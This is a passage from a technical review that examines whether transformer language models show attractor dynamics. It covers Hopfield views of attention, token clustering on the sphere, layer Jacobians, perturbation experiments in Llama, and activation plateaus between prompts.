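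A transformer layer also takes only one step. From d = 0.2 with β = 10, one step produces a mixture of 88% of one pattern and 12% of the other, while the attractor is a nearly pure pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step is enough for well-separated patterns, but in that case further steps would change little. Picking the key with the largest dot product would then give almost the same answer without any attractor.

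The next layer does not take a second step of the same retrieval, because it computes new queries and keys from the altered tokens with different matrices, which changes both the stored patterns and the energy. Each layer also adds the output of attention to the old vector instead of replacing it. In the two-pattern example, this alone would make the state longer at every step, without limit, unless normalization rescaled it. The MLP then changes the result again, and a later section describes evidence that MLPs create plateaus of their own.

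Some transformer designs extend the connection with Hopfield networks. Al Mubasher and Awad describe the Energy Transformer, in which the whole transformer block descends a single energy function. Other researchers train transformers to reach a fixed point by repeating the same layers.

### What trained heads do

A transformer layer usually contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues examined the heads of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each head they counted how many tokens it takes to account for 90% of the attention weight, and then took the median over many texts. For a text of 512 tokens, their four classes are:

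| Tokens that receive 90% of the attention | Interpretation as a Hopfield network | Where such heads are common |
|---|---|---|
| more than 256 | average over a very large group or everything | first layers |
| 65 to 256 | average over a large group | layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | average over a medium group | last layers |
| 16 or fewer | small group or single pattern | layers 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues also tracked a smaller BERT during training. Many heads in its middle layers switched to the narrowest class after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply for the second time, and then changed little. Since the heads in the first layers average broadly, they proposed replacing those heads with fixed bell-shaped weights that depend only on position. In the standard BERT this would take 1,024 numbers per head instead of 98,304.

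The counts measure how widely a head spreads its attention in one step, not where repeated steps would lead. In the two-pattern example with β = 1, a query of (5, 0) puts 99% of the weight on the first pattern. By this measure the head retrieves a single pattern, yet further updates reduce d from 0.99 to 0.46 and then 0.22, and the state ends at the average of the two patterns. Calling the trained heads metastable states therefore goes beyond what was measured.

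General modern Hopfield networks contain a second group of neurons, with one neuron for each stored pattern. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) shows that attention corresponds to the limit in which this group responds instantly. Without that assumption, the group has a state of its own, and adding such a hidden state to attention improved the transformers trained in the paper. The result suggests that the theory is useful for designing layers, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary layers settle.

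### Tokens as particles on a sphere

In Ramsauer's network the stored patterns stay fixed while one state moves. In a transformer every token supplies both a query and a key, so the patterns move as well. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, describe the tokens as particles that attract each other. Normalization keeps every token's vector xᵢ at length 1, on the surface of a sphere, and each token moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens:

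dxᵢ/dt = the part of Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ that is tangent to the sphere

The weight pᵢⱼ is the softmax of β xᵢ·xⱼ over all tokens j, so a token moves mainly toward those it already resembles.

The model makes strong assumptions. Each token's vector serves as its query, key and value. There is one attention head and no MLP, and tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The same rule applies at all times, and time is continuous, so tokens move smoothly and indefinitely instead of passing through separate layers.

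Under these assumptions, in three or more dimensions and for any β, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. (The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have probability zero if the starting positions are random.) The proof again uses an energy, here one that rises:

E = (1/(2βn²)) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

where n is the number of tokens. The energy is highest when all the tokens coincide. Every other stationary arrangement has a direction along which the energy rises, so it is a saddle at best, and almost no starting arrangement ends there. The essential argument came from earlier work on how particles on a sphere synchronize. Geshkovski and colleagues add that the approach is exponentially fast when random tokens have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, because the tokens then all start in the same hemisphere.

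The tokens can converge to any common point on the sphere, depending on where they start. The attractor is therefore continuous, like a line attractor, but a language model that reached it would have the same vector for every token in the text.

### Clusters that last for a long time

How soon the collapse comes depends on β. For two tokens, if c is the cosine of the angle between them, the general formula simplifies to

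dc/dt = 2(1 − c²) / (exp(β(1 − c)) + 1)

If the tokens start at right angles, c reaches 0.9 after about 2 units of time when β = 1, but only after about 460 when β = 9. If one layer counts as one unit of time, reaching 0.9 with β = 9 takes far more layers than language models have.

With more tokens, those that start close together merge long before the rest. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw the tokens gather into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and stay there for some time. They left a proof for large β as an open problem. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews the later work that proved it. If the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group contracts within a time proportional to β, and the resulting clusters last for a time that grows exponentially with β. The two closest clusters then merge, and after another long wait,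 the next pair does too. The energy rises in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches.

These clusters are also called metastable, but in a different sense from Ramsauer's. His metastable states are fixed points, where a state can stay forever, whereas the tokens eventually leave these clustered arrangements. In Sussillo and Barak's terms, the arrangements are slow points near saddles. The distinction may not matter for a model with a few dozen layers, because it produces its output before the clusters have time to merge.

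Clusters can be useful in a model designed around them. *Clustering in Pure-Attention Hardmax Transformers and its Role in Sentiment Analysis* (Alcalde Zafra, Fantuzzi and Zuazua, 2025) studies separate layers instead of continuous time, with attention that selects only the best match. It proves that the tokens converge to clusters determined by certain "leader" tokens, and applies the result to classifying texts as positive or negative. The recurrent networks in the previous section did this task by adding up words along a line, so the task does not require one particular kind of attractor.

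### Toward realistic models

Later work has relaxed the assumptions one or two at a time. Whether a model normalizes before or after attention mainly affects how fast the tokens converge. The original model normalizes each token after attention, and the remaining difference between tokens shrinks roughly as e^(−2t). Models such as GPT and LLaMA normalize before attention and let the vectors grow. Longer vectors turn more slowly, and according to Rigollet the difference shrinks only as 1/t². The tokens still converge to a single point, but a model of limited depth stays further from it.

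Long texts speed up the collapse because, with a fixed β, attention over many tokens becomes nearly uniform. To counter this, some models let β grow with the logarithm of the text's length n, so that β = γ ln n. Rigollet describes a sharp threshold in a simplified case where every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the outputs of one attention layer all approach the same direction as n grows. Above the threshold, their similarity stays at ρ. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2, where one layer raises the similarity to 0.8.

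Changing the values can prevent the collapse. If each value is the negative of its token's vector, the tokens repel each other and spread out. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave every layer its own random value matrix, as in a transformer before training. They proved that this randomness prevents the collapse to one cluster, and that two tokens settle at opposite points of the sphere with positive probability. The single attractor in the original theorem therefore depends on a choice of weights that no real model uses.

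Several clusters can also be truly stationary. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds a large continuous family of such fixed points in a model where tokens cannot attend to themselves and the numbers of tokens and dimensions grow together without limit. This does not contradict the original theorem, which holds when both numbers are fixed. At small β, averaging still erases the differences between tokens.

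GPT-style models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) reports stable separate clusters under this restriction. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) considers what happens when the attention pattern also changes over time, and illustrates it with a ball on a hill whose summit moves:

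dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r(t))

A ball at 0.2 rolls toward the end point at 1 as long as the summit r stays at 0. If the summit moves to 0.6 when the ball has reached 0.4, the ball turns round and rolls toward −1. So a token's basin at one layer is not enough to predict its final cluster if later layers move the boundary.

### Clusters in trained models

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Geshkovski and colleagues tested ALBERT XLarge, a relative of BERT that fits the assumption of a constant rule because it repeats one layer with the same weights. They ran it on a paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the similarity of every pair of tokens. More and more pairs approached a similarity of 1 over the model's 24 layers, and the effect was stronger when they ran it for 48. This agrees with the theory, but they tested only one text on one unusual model.

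A post on the forum LessWrong, *transformers resist their own architecture*, extends the test to nine texts and several sizes of GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. It also compares trained models with copies that have random weights of the same overall size. In the random copy of GPT-2 Large, most pairs of tokens had a similarity above 0.9 by layer 5, while the tokens in the trained model stayed much further apart. The random copy did not collapse completely, and the post suggests that this is because each layer pulls the tokens toward a different point. The random layers studied by Fedorov and colleagues also did not bring all the tokens into a single cluster.

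A clustering program placed about half of the tokens in clusters and found around 50 clusters in each trained model. This is weak support for the theory, since the program accepted clusters as small as two tokens and put a similar share of tokens in clusters in the random model. The energy in the theorem is a more specific test. It rose steadily in the random models, as the theory predicts, but not in any trained model on any text. The post calculates this energy directly from the tokens' similarities, without the trained query, key and value matrices, so some other energy might still rise in trained models.

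The post also ran ALBERT Base for more layers than the 12 used in training. Up to layer 12, the tokens kept spreading over many directions. After that, the number of directions fell, and by about layer 20 all the tokens had reached the same point. This trained model therefore collapsed as the theory predicts, but only after the layer where it would normally have produced its output.

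## The path of an activation through the layers

ALBERT could run past its normal depth because it repeats one layer. Most language models have separate weights for each layer and stop after the last one. This is the most basic objection to describing them with attractors, which depend on where states go as time continues. An ordinary transformer could only settle within its fixed number of layers, so researchers need a measure of settling that works over a fixed number of steps.

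### Contraction over a few layers

Contraction is one such measure, because it only requires comparing two states at the start and end of a chosen range of layers. Suppose we add a small push d₀ to an activation. To a good approximation, each layer multiplies the push by that layer's Jacobian, so after three layers it has become

d₃ = J₃ J₂ J₁ d₀

If each of three layers multiplied any small change in the activation by a fixed gain, and the gains were 0.5, 1.5 and 0.4, a change of 0.1 would become 0.05, then 0.075, then 0.03. The overall gain would be 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the three layers together would contract the change even though the middle one expands it. A fourth layer with a gain of 4 would raise the overall gain to 1.2, so whether the layers contract or expand a change depends on which layers are included.

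In a real model the product is a large matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The factors by which it does so are its singular values. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, convert each singular value s over T layers into a rate per layer, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

χ = (1/T) ln s

A negative χ means the push shrinks. For a gain of 0.3 over three layers, χ is −0.40. The usual Lyapunov exponent is the limit of χ as T goes to infinity, and Ostrow and colleagues point out that a transformer has no such limit.

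They use these rates to explain Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over many texts and translates the result into words. According to their analysis, the average favours directions in which a push grows through the layers and has similar effects in different texts. Tests on four open models supported this. A model therefore doesn't contract or expand as a whole. Strong contraction in every direction would erase the differences between prompts. The average Jacobian can also be unlike the Jacobian for any single text, so contraction on average does not establish contraction for a given prompt.

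Measuring layers one at a time can also mislead. Suppose one layer doubles x and divides y by 4, and the next divides x by 4 and doubles y. Each layer doubles pushes along one axis, but together they halve every push. Farid found a related pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models. Training made each layer stretch pushes more, but it also made the directions stretched by consecutive layers less aligned.

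The residual stream makes contraction harder. Because a layer adds its output to what is already there, its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the added part. A layer that does not respond to a push therefore passes it on at full size. The push shrinks only if some layer cancels part of it. To halve the push, for example, a layer has to write minus half of it into the stream. Khona and Fiete's feedforward connection, by contrast, erases a disturbance by not transmitting it.

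### When the residual stream grows

That argument holds for the absolute size of a push, but researchers often measure angles instead. A push of length 1 at right angles to a residual-stream vector of length 10 turns the vector by about 5.7 degrees. If later layers lengthen the vector to 100 and leave the push unchanged, the angle falls to about 0.57 degrees. The disturbed and undisturbed runs then look more alike by this measure, although no layer has corrected the disturbance.

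Growth of this kind is normal. When a layer adds an update u to the vector x, the squared length changes by

2x·u + |u|²

The vector gets shorter only if the update points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls this a built-in bias toward longer vectors and finds lengths up to 120 times greater in standard models than in a design that removes the bias. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the growth as inevitable in the common designs, and the Beam model counteracts it by dividing the residual stream by the square root of the number of sublayers added so far. Jaca and colleagues write that normalization keeps trajectories bounded, but in most models it rescales only the copy that each sublayer uses, and the stream keeps growing.

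*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measures how much the activation vector's length grows over the layers it analyses, and finds a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. It also fits a model of how the state changes from one layer to the next. When the logarithm of the vector's length is included as an extra variable, the fastest-growing direction in the fit expands by 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291 per layer, within 3% of the measured growth in length of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. Because typical lengths keep changing, the distribution of states cannot stay the same through the layers.

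Normalization makes later layers respond to the push's size relative to the whole vector, so a push that has lost nine tenths of its angle also loses much of its influence. But this happens to pushes in nearly every direction, and the state isn't returning to any particular place. The layers might even be amplifying the push. If it doubles while the stream grows tenfold, its angle still falls to a fifth. Cosine similarity depends only on angle, so any claim of convergence based on it needs a comparison with the growth of the stream.

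### Moving the state in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested for attractors more directly, by moving a model's activations and watching where they went. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, or "units". Recording the residual stream before every attention step and every MLP gives 64 sublayers. They first followed the last token of each of 1,000 short texts without disturbing its activations.

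A unit's activations at successive sublayers were strongly correlated, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The activation vector moved further per sublayer in later layers, especially in the last third of the model. Successive vectors also pointed in increasingly similar directions, though a residual stream that grows in magnitude would produce some of this similarity anyway.

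Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change from one sublayer to the next. The curves went round an average of 10.74 times over the 64 sublayers, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They liken this to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed paths that a system could follow forever but that nearby states drift away from.

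The rotations are weaker evidence than this suggests. A plot of any fluctuating quantity against its own rate of change tends to circle, because the point moves right while the rate is positive and left while it is negative. About 10.7 turns in 64 sublayers means a typical unit rises and falls once every six sublayers. The shuffled control confirms that the order of the layers matters, which is expected because each layer adds to the result of the one before. A periodic orbit also needs a repeated rule that brings the state back to where it started, and Llama's layers do not repeat.

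The second experiment is closer to the tests on mice. Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions in which the activations vary most and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane they form. They moved the activation to each grid point at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31 and drew arrows showing its movement over the next 12 sublayers. If the original path attracts nearby states, the arrows should point back toward it.

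The abstract places "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers", and the discussion agrees. The results section reports the best recovery in the middle. A shorter conference version by Fernando and Guitchounts gives yet another account:

| Layer where the state was moved | Results in the longer paper | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | varied widely, often ended far from the original path | pulled back |
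| 7 | recovered better | pulled back |
| 15 and 23 | recovered better | moved consistently, but not back |
| 31 | even less recovery than at layer 0 | moved consistently, but not back |

The accounts agree that a state perturbed at layer 7 shows recovery and one perturbed at layer 31 does not. Their remaining disagreement may come partly from how long the state is followed, since it can move back toward its original path for 12 sublayers and still end up elsewhere. The result at layer 31 is weak evidence in any case, because a state perturbed there has only two sublayers left in which to recover.

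The way the researchers moved the states is a larger problem. A grid point specifies only two numbers, and the researchers filled in the rest with the average activation over all texts and all sublayers. At layer 7, the model therefore received a vector that was partly an average of much later layers and had lost nearly everything specific to the prompt. Ordinary text would be unlikely to produce such a state. Also, even if a state returned in the plane, that would not show what happened in the other 4,094 dimensions.

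All the disturbed runs also used one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Attention could have helped restore the path by copying information from any tokens whose activations had not moved, which would not be attraction. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not reveal how the model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other texts. Later experiments on whether layers correct disturbed activations used more natural disturbances. The study is a reasonable first attempt at the right experiment, but it does not establish an attractor in any part of the model.

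### A common path that does not narrow

Undisturbed activations are easier to interpret, and different prompts follow similar paths. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut Thoreau's Walden into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The paths formed a tight bundle. Keeping only the 256 most important of the 1,024 dimensions after each layer changed the predicted next-word probabilities about a tenth as much as they differ between unrelated texts. The important directions rotate slowly from layer to layer, so the model still uses the full space across its layers.

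To describe the motion, Sarfati and colleagues rotate and stretch the whole cloud of activations from its shape at one layer to its shape at a later one, and treat what is left over as random noise:

later state = (rotation and stretch) × earlier state + noise

The model has no randomness here, so the "noise" is whatever the linear rule fails to predict. A linear classifier told real states from predicted ones with only 46% to 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This match is partly built in, because the rule takes the stretch from the cloud's measured extent at both layers. The predicted cloud therefore has the right extent in every direction for the texts used to build the rule.

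The variance of the errors for individual texts grows as e^(0.18t), where t is the number of the later layer, so their typical size increases by about 9% per layer. This is close to the rate at which the vectors lengthen in GPT-2 small. The cloud also stretches more after each layer. The paths therefore run alongside each other without converging, and the absolute distances between them grow. A line attractor would pull states toward the line from the sides, and these measurements show no such pull.

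A much simpler explanation for the common path could be that every layer adds a large component that is the same for almost any text. Random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The paths in an untrained GPT-2 were straight and nearly parallel. When Sarfati and colleagues reset only layers 13 to 24, the activations stopped travelling at layer 12 and only diffused, so training creates the motion along the path. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in its deviation from the average path. If so, a model that corrected those deviations would discard that meaning.

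The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, except in the last layer of the three newer models.

### Layers that stretch the same directions

Layers can act in a coordinated way even though their weights differ. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed layer Jacobians for more than 30 language models, leaving out the identity part that comes from the residual connection. In trained models, but not untrained ones, the directions that one layer stretches most were closely aligned with those of other layers. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, this alignment grew steadily during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers. Across models, alignment explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than model size did, but this correlation does not show that alignment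 makes a model better.

This makes the layers more like repetitions of one rule, which partly answers the objection that their weights differ. But it isn't evidence of contraction, because the layers could also amplify a push. If 30 layers each stretch the same direction by 10%, a push in that direction grows more than 17-fold. Aubry and colleagues found that the vectors in most trained models grow exponentially with depth, and they show that alignment could produce this growth under certain assumptions.

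Aubry and colleagues' result appears to conflict with Farid's finding that training makes the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned, but the two studies may measure different things. Aubry and colleagues ask whether two layers have the same input directions and the same output directions. Stretching compounds only if the output direction of one layer is also an input direction of the next.

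They also found that training makes the paths straighter. A perfectly straight path scores 1 on their measure, and the average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. The trained paths are straighter than a path of 32 steps all at right angles to each other, which would score 5.7, but they are still far from straight.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested whether a small linear model can predict the effect of pushing an activation in a chosen direction. For each of several concepts, such as toxicity, irony and sentiment, they found a direction that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. They pushed the last token's activation along this direction before a given layer, then measured how much the concept's score changed at the end of the network. Repeating this at every layer gave a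 profile of the model's sensitivity by layer. They then predicted this profile with a linear model that had only 32 dimensions and held the other tokens fixed.

The predictions improved with model size. The rank correlation between predicted and measured profiles, which is 1 if the layers come out in the same order, averaged 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. The ordinary correlations were 0.68, 0.74 and 0.997. Steering with a push spread over the layers according to the linear model usually took less energy than pushing equally at every layer, often by a factor of two to five.

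These are three sizes of one old model family, so whether the trend continues in current models is an open question. A good linear fit also isn't evidence for or against attractors. Any smooth system looks linear if the push is small enough, so the notable finding is that 32 dimensions suffice. For example, the neuron x' = tanh(2x) is almost linear near its attractor at 0.957, but a linear model fitted there would not show the second attractor at −0.957, because a linear system can't have two separate attractors. To find a boundary between basins, researchers would have to push far enough to cross it.

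The sensitivity profiles give a hint about contraction. For some concepts, a push had more effect the later it came, so an early push must have either shrunk or rotated into directions that do not affect the score. The profile alone is not enough to distinguish these two possibilities. For other concepts, the effect was greatest over a broad range of middle and late layers.

### Similar prompts in similar places

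Further evidence comes from prompts about the same subject. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars. At layer 24 the activations formed four clear groups, even though the prompts shared almost no keywords. Programming languages separated best at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers up to each of these points act as a contraction, which draws all prompts about a concept into an attractor for it.

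Their method assumes much of this. They estimate an attractor by averaging the activations of the prompts, but any group of points has an average, whether or not anything attracts them to it. They also fit a single linear map with a constant offset and apply it repeatedly to carry the activations from layer 0 to the group at layer 24. They require this map to be a contraction, which always has one attracting fixed point, so the fitted map would have an attractor even if the model had none.

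The averages are still useful. When Chytas and Singh converted the average for Harry Potter into words, the top results included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and the pound sign, which did not appear in the prompts. They also built a filter that blocks answers about certain fictional authors when an activation is similar enough to a stored average. On the hardest version of a standard test, the overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.67 to 19.54 on a scale of 100, while the score for other abilities fell only from 62.67 to 61.34. The filter requires the fictional authors' activations to be separable, but it does not require them to attract anything.

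Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, offer a numerical measure of convergence. They ran 150 prompts through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt. Thirty of the prompts were about animals, vehicles or emotions. For these, the researchers computed at each layer

convergence index = average distance between categories − average distance within a category

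after scaling every vector to length 1. The index was near zero in early layers and peaked at 0.41, 0.58 and 0.53 in the three models. With randomly assigned categories it stayed at 0.02 or 0.03.

The control shows that the categories are real, but not that prompts within a category move toward each other, because the index also rises if the categories move apart. Suppose two animal prompts are at 0 and 2 on a line and two vehicle prompts are at 1 and 3. If a layer adds 10 to the animal prompts, they move to 10 and 12. The unscaled index rises from −0.5 to 7, although the animal prompts are still 2 apart.

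Scaling the vectors to length 1 brings back the problem of the growing stream. If two prompts start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a layer adds (10, 10) to both, they stay 1.41 apart, but the distance between the scaled vectors falls from 1.41 to 0.095. A model that adds the same "this is about animals" vector to every animal prompt would therefore make the prompts appear to converge by this measure without removing any difference between them.

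Pandey and Singh also found that the path turns more sharply for reasoning problems, at an average of 0.71 to 0.83 radians per layer, than for small changes in wording, at 0.27 to 0.31. When an ambiguous word such as "bank" appeared in two different contexts, its activations were similar at first and separated from about a fifth of the way through the model. A saddle point could be sending the states to different attractors, or attention could just be adding different context to each copy of the word.

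The reported sizes of this separation are inconsistent and should be treated with caution. Pandey and Singh report a 5.6-fold increase in GPT-2 in the text, but their average distances, 0.11 and 0.67, imply about 6.1-fold. The caption of the figure that plots the separation gives 6.5-fold and attributes it to "mock data". They also stress that their findings are correlations and that only interventions could show whether the geometry affects what the model does.

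One would expect any model that recognizes subjects to produce similar activations for similar prompts. The recurrent networks that classified film reviews also represented similar reviews similarly, but researchers could switch off those networks' input and see the state come to rest on a line. A comparable test for a transformer would push the activation for one Harry Potter prompt away from the others, at a layer before they form a group, and check whether the absolute distance shrinks again. The test would also have to show that the layers do not shrink every push equally.

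### Basins defined by the output

A more cautious approach drops the requirement that states come together. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) defines a basin as a set of states at a given layer, each covering all the tokens, that the remaining layers turn into the same output or nearly the same probabilities. The definition is specific to that layer and depends on how much change in the output one tolerates. Nishikawa and colleagues say explicitly that these are not basins of attraction in the classical sense.

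The critical depth for a token is the layer from which attention has little further effect on the output. To find it, we switch off attention's contribution from layer k onward and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones. The critical depth is the first k for which the output changes by no more than a tolerance ε, whether we switch attention off from k or from any later layer. The activation may continue to change beyond this depth in ways that do not affect the output.

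Nishikawa and colleagues tried this on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and illustrated it with two prompts. In one prompt, they switched off attention for every token except the last and examined the predictions at the words "recognition" and "symbolic". The predictions generally changed less when the intervention began later, though the pattern differed between the two words. The researchers interpret this as an early stage in which attention selects a basin and a later stage in which the MLPs refine the state within it.

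The number of layers removed explains part of the result. An intervention that begins at layer 20 removes 4 layers of attention, while one that begins at layer 2 removes 22, so the later one should usually do less damage. Comparing attention with the MLPs avoids this problem, because both interventions can start at the same layer. Switching off the MLPs from an early layer pushed the model's original first choice down the ranking by several orders of magnitude, far more than switching off attention did. This is evidence that the two components differ, at least in this model. The researchers did not choose a tolerance, so they report no critical depths.

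The definition is also very easy to satisfy. Every state leads to some output, so if "the same output" means the same most likely word, every state belongs to some basin. Even the rule x' = x, which never changes the state, has two such basins if the network answers "yes" for positive numbers and "no" for negative ones. Basins of this kind are interesting if the output hardly changes across most of a basin and then changes abruptly at its edge. Researchers can check this by gradually moving an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another.

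## Moving gradually from one prompt to another

To find out whether a model's output changes abruptly between two prompts, researchers blend the prompts' activations and watch the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs such as these:

- The house at the end of the street was very
- The house at the end of the street was in

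The most likely next token is "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second. Because only the last token differs, the prompts' activations after the first layer also differ only there. Let A be the last token's activation in the first prompt and B its activation in the second. Janiak and colleagues replaced A with the blend

A + α(B − A)

and ran the remaining layers. When α is 0, this is an ordinary run on the first prompt, and when α is 1 it is the same as a run on the second. In between, the model has to process a vector that probably no text would produce. For 50 evenly spaced values of α, they measured how far the output had moved from its starting point:

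d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

F stands for all the layers after the first, and its output is the last token's vector after the final layer. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a relative distance that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

If every step in α had the same effect, the relative distance would follow a straight line. For the two prompts about the house in Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, it instead stays low at first, jumps, and then levels off near 1. The flat parts are *activation plateaus*. Janiak and colleagues call a set of activations that lead to nearly the same output a *stable region*. The gap between the model's scores for "quiet" and "a" follows a similar curve, so the jump is also a change in what the model predicts.

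### Plateaus around real activations

Janiak and colleagues built on an experiment that Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran on the smallest GPT-2 in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the last token's activation after the first layer and rotated it in random directions. They started either from real activations, taken from ten-token pieces of web text, or from artificial vectors, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. The output barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, but it began to change immediately when they rotated an artificial one.

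In a second experiment they always started from a real activation and pushed it toward either another real activation or an artificial one. The output changed sooner on the way to a real activation, which suggested that the model is more sensitive to directions that carry meaning. Heimersheim later added a note to the post expressing less confidence in this result, because Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, had found a flaw in the comparison. A push from x toward a target t has the direction t − x, so it removes the original activation as well as adding the new one. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. This doubt doesn't extend to the first experiment, which compared starting points and used the same kind of push for both.

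The choice of measurement can also create a false plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel mostly used the KL divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities have changed. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even if the push comes after the last layer, just before the model converts its vector into scores. Converting scores into probabilities could be enough to cause this. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the difference between their scores falls linearly from 5 to −5. At six evenly spaced points, the first token's probability is 0.99, 0.95, 0.73, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.01. This curve has two plateaus with a drop between them, even though no layer affected its shape.

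Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the distance between final-layer vectors, as Janiak and colleagues did. The plateaus remained but sloped gently upward. In 1,000 blends of one real activation into another, the steepest point came 52% of the way along on average, and usually between 30% and 70%. The plateaus were flatter around real activations than around artificial ones, including ones built from components that a separate program had extracted from real activations.

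### The effects of size and training

In a larger test, Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through two families of open models, Qwen2 and OLMo, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, and the smaller OLMo model stopped improving earlier than the larger one. The curves were close to straight lines in untrained models.

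Janiak and colleagues also recorded the steepest slope for each pair separately. The median of these slopes rose too, so the average curve did not steepen only because the jumps of different pairs moved to the same value of α. They then took a flat slice of the activation space through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely its output matched the outputs of those three activations. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, patches of solid colour appeared with increasingly sharp edges, and some patches seemed to split.

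Psychologists call a similar effect in people *categorical perception*. People perceive a smoothly varying stimulus as belonging to separate categories and notice differences best near the boundary. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), researchers first demonstrated this in 1957 with speech sounds and still disagree about whether it comes from learning the categories or from the way the stimuli are represented. In language models, untrained models produce nearly straight lines, which suggests that the plateaus come from learning.

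Janiak and colleagues suggest that the stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave almost straight lines, which they interpret as a sign that both activations are in the same region. The relative distance isn't enough to establish this, because it is divided by d(1), so every curve ends at 1 whether the two outputs are nearly identical or very different. A straight line means that the output changes evenly, but it would take a small d(1) to show that the output hardly changes. The difference between the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

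The slope may depend more on the last token than on the passage's meaning. Among the unrelated passages, the pairs with the gentlest slopes all ended in the same token, while those with the steepest slopes ended in different ones. "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", for instance, share little except their ending. After only one layer, attention has added little context, so the last token's activation still depends largely on which token it is. When Janiak and colleagues blended activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

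They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Google's Gemma models, and they did not explain the exception. The exception may not apply to every Gemma model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, though they used rotations instead of blends between two prompts. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) found that activations in Gemma-2-2B cluster mainly by type of token, while those in Llama-3.1-8B cluster more by meaning. This difference might be relevant to the missing plateaus, but nobody has linked the two.

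### Stable regions and polytopes

Researchers had already divided activation space into regions in another way. A network of ReLUs is linear as long as the same neurons stay positive, so each set of positive neurons defines a region with flat sides, called a linear region or *polytope*. The exact definition varies, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists six common versions. Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so the definition applies only approximately. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, replaces the smooth functions with ReLU-based approximations to obtain linear regions.

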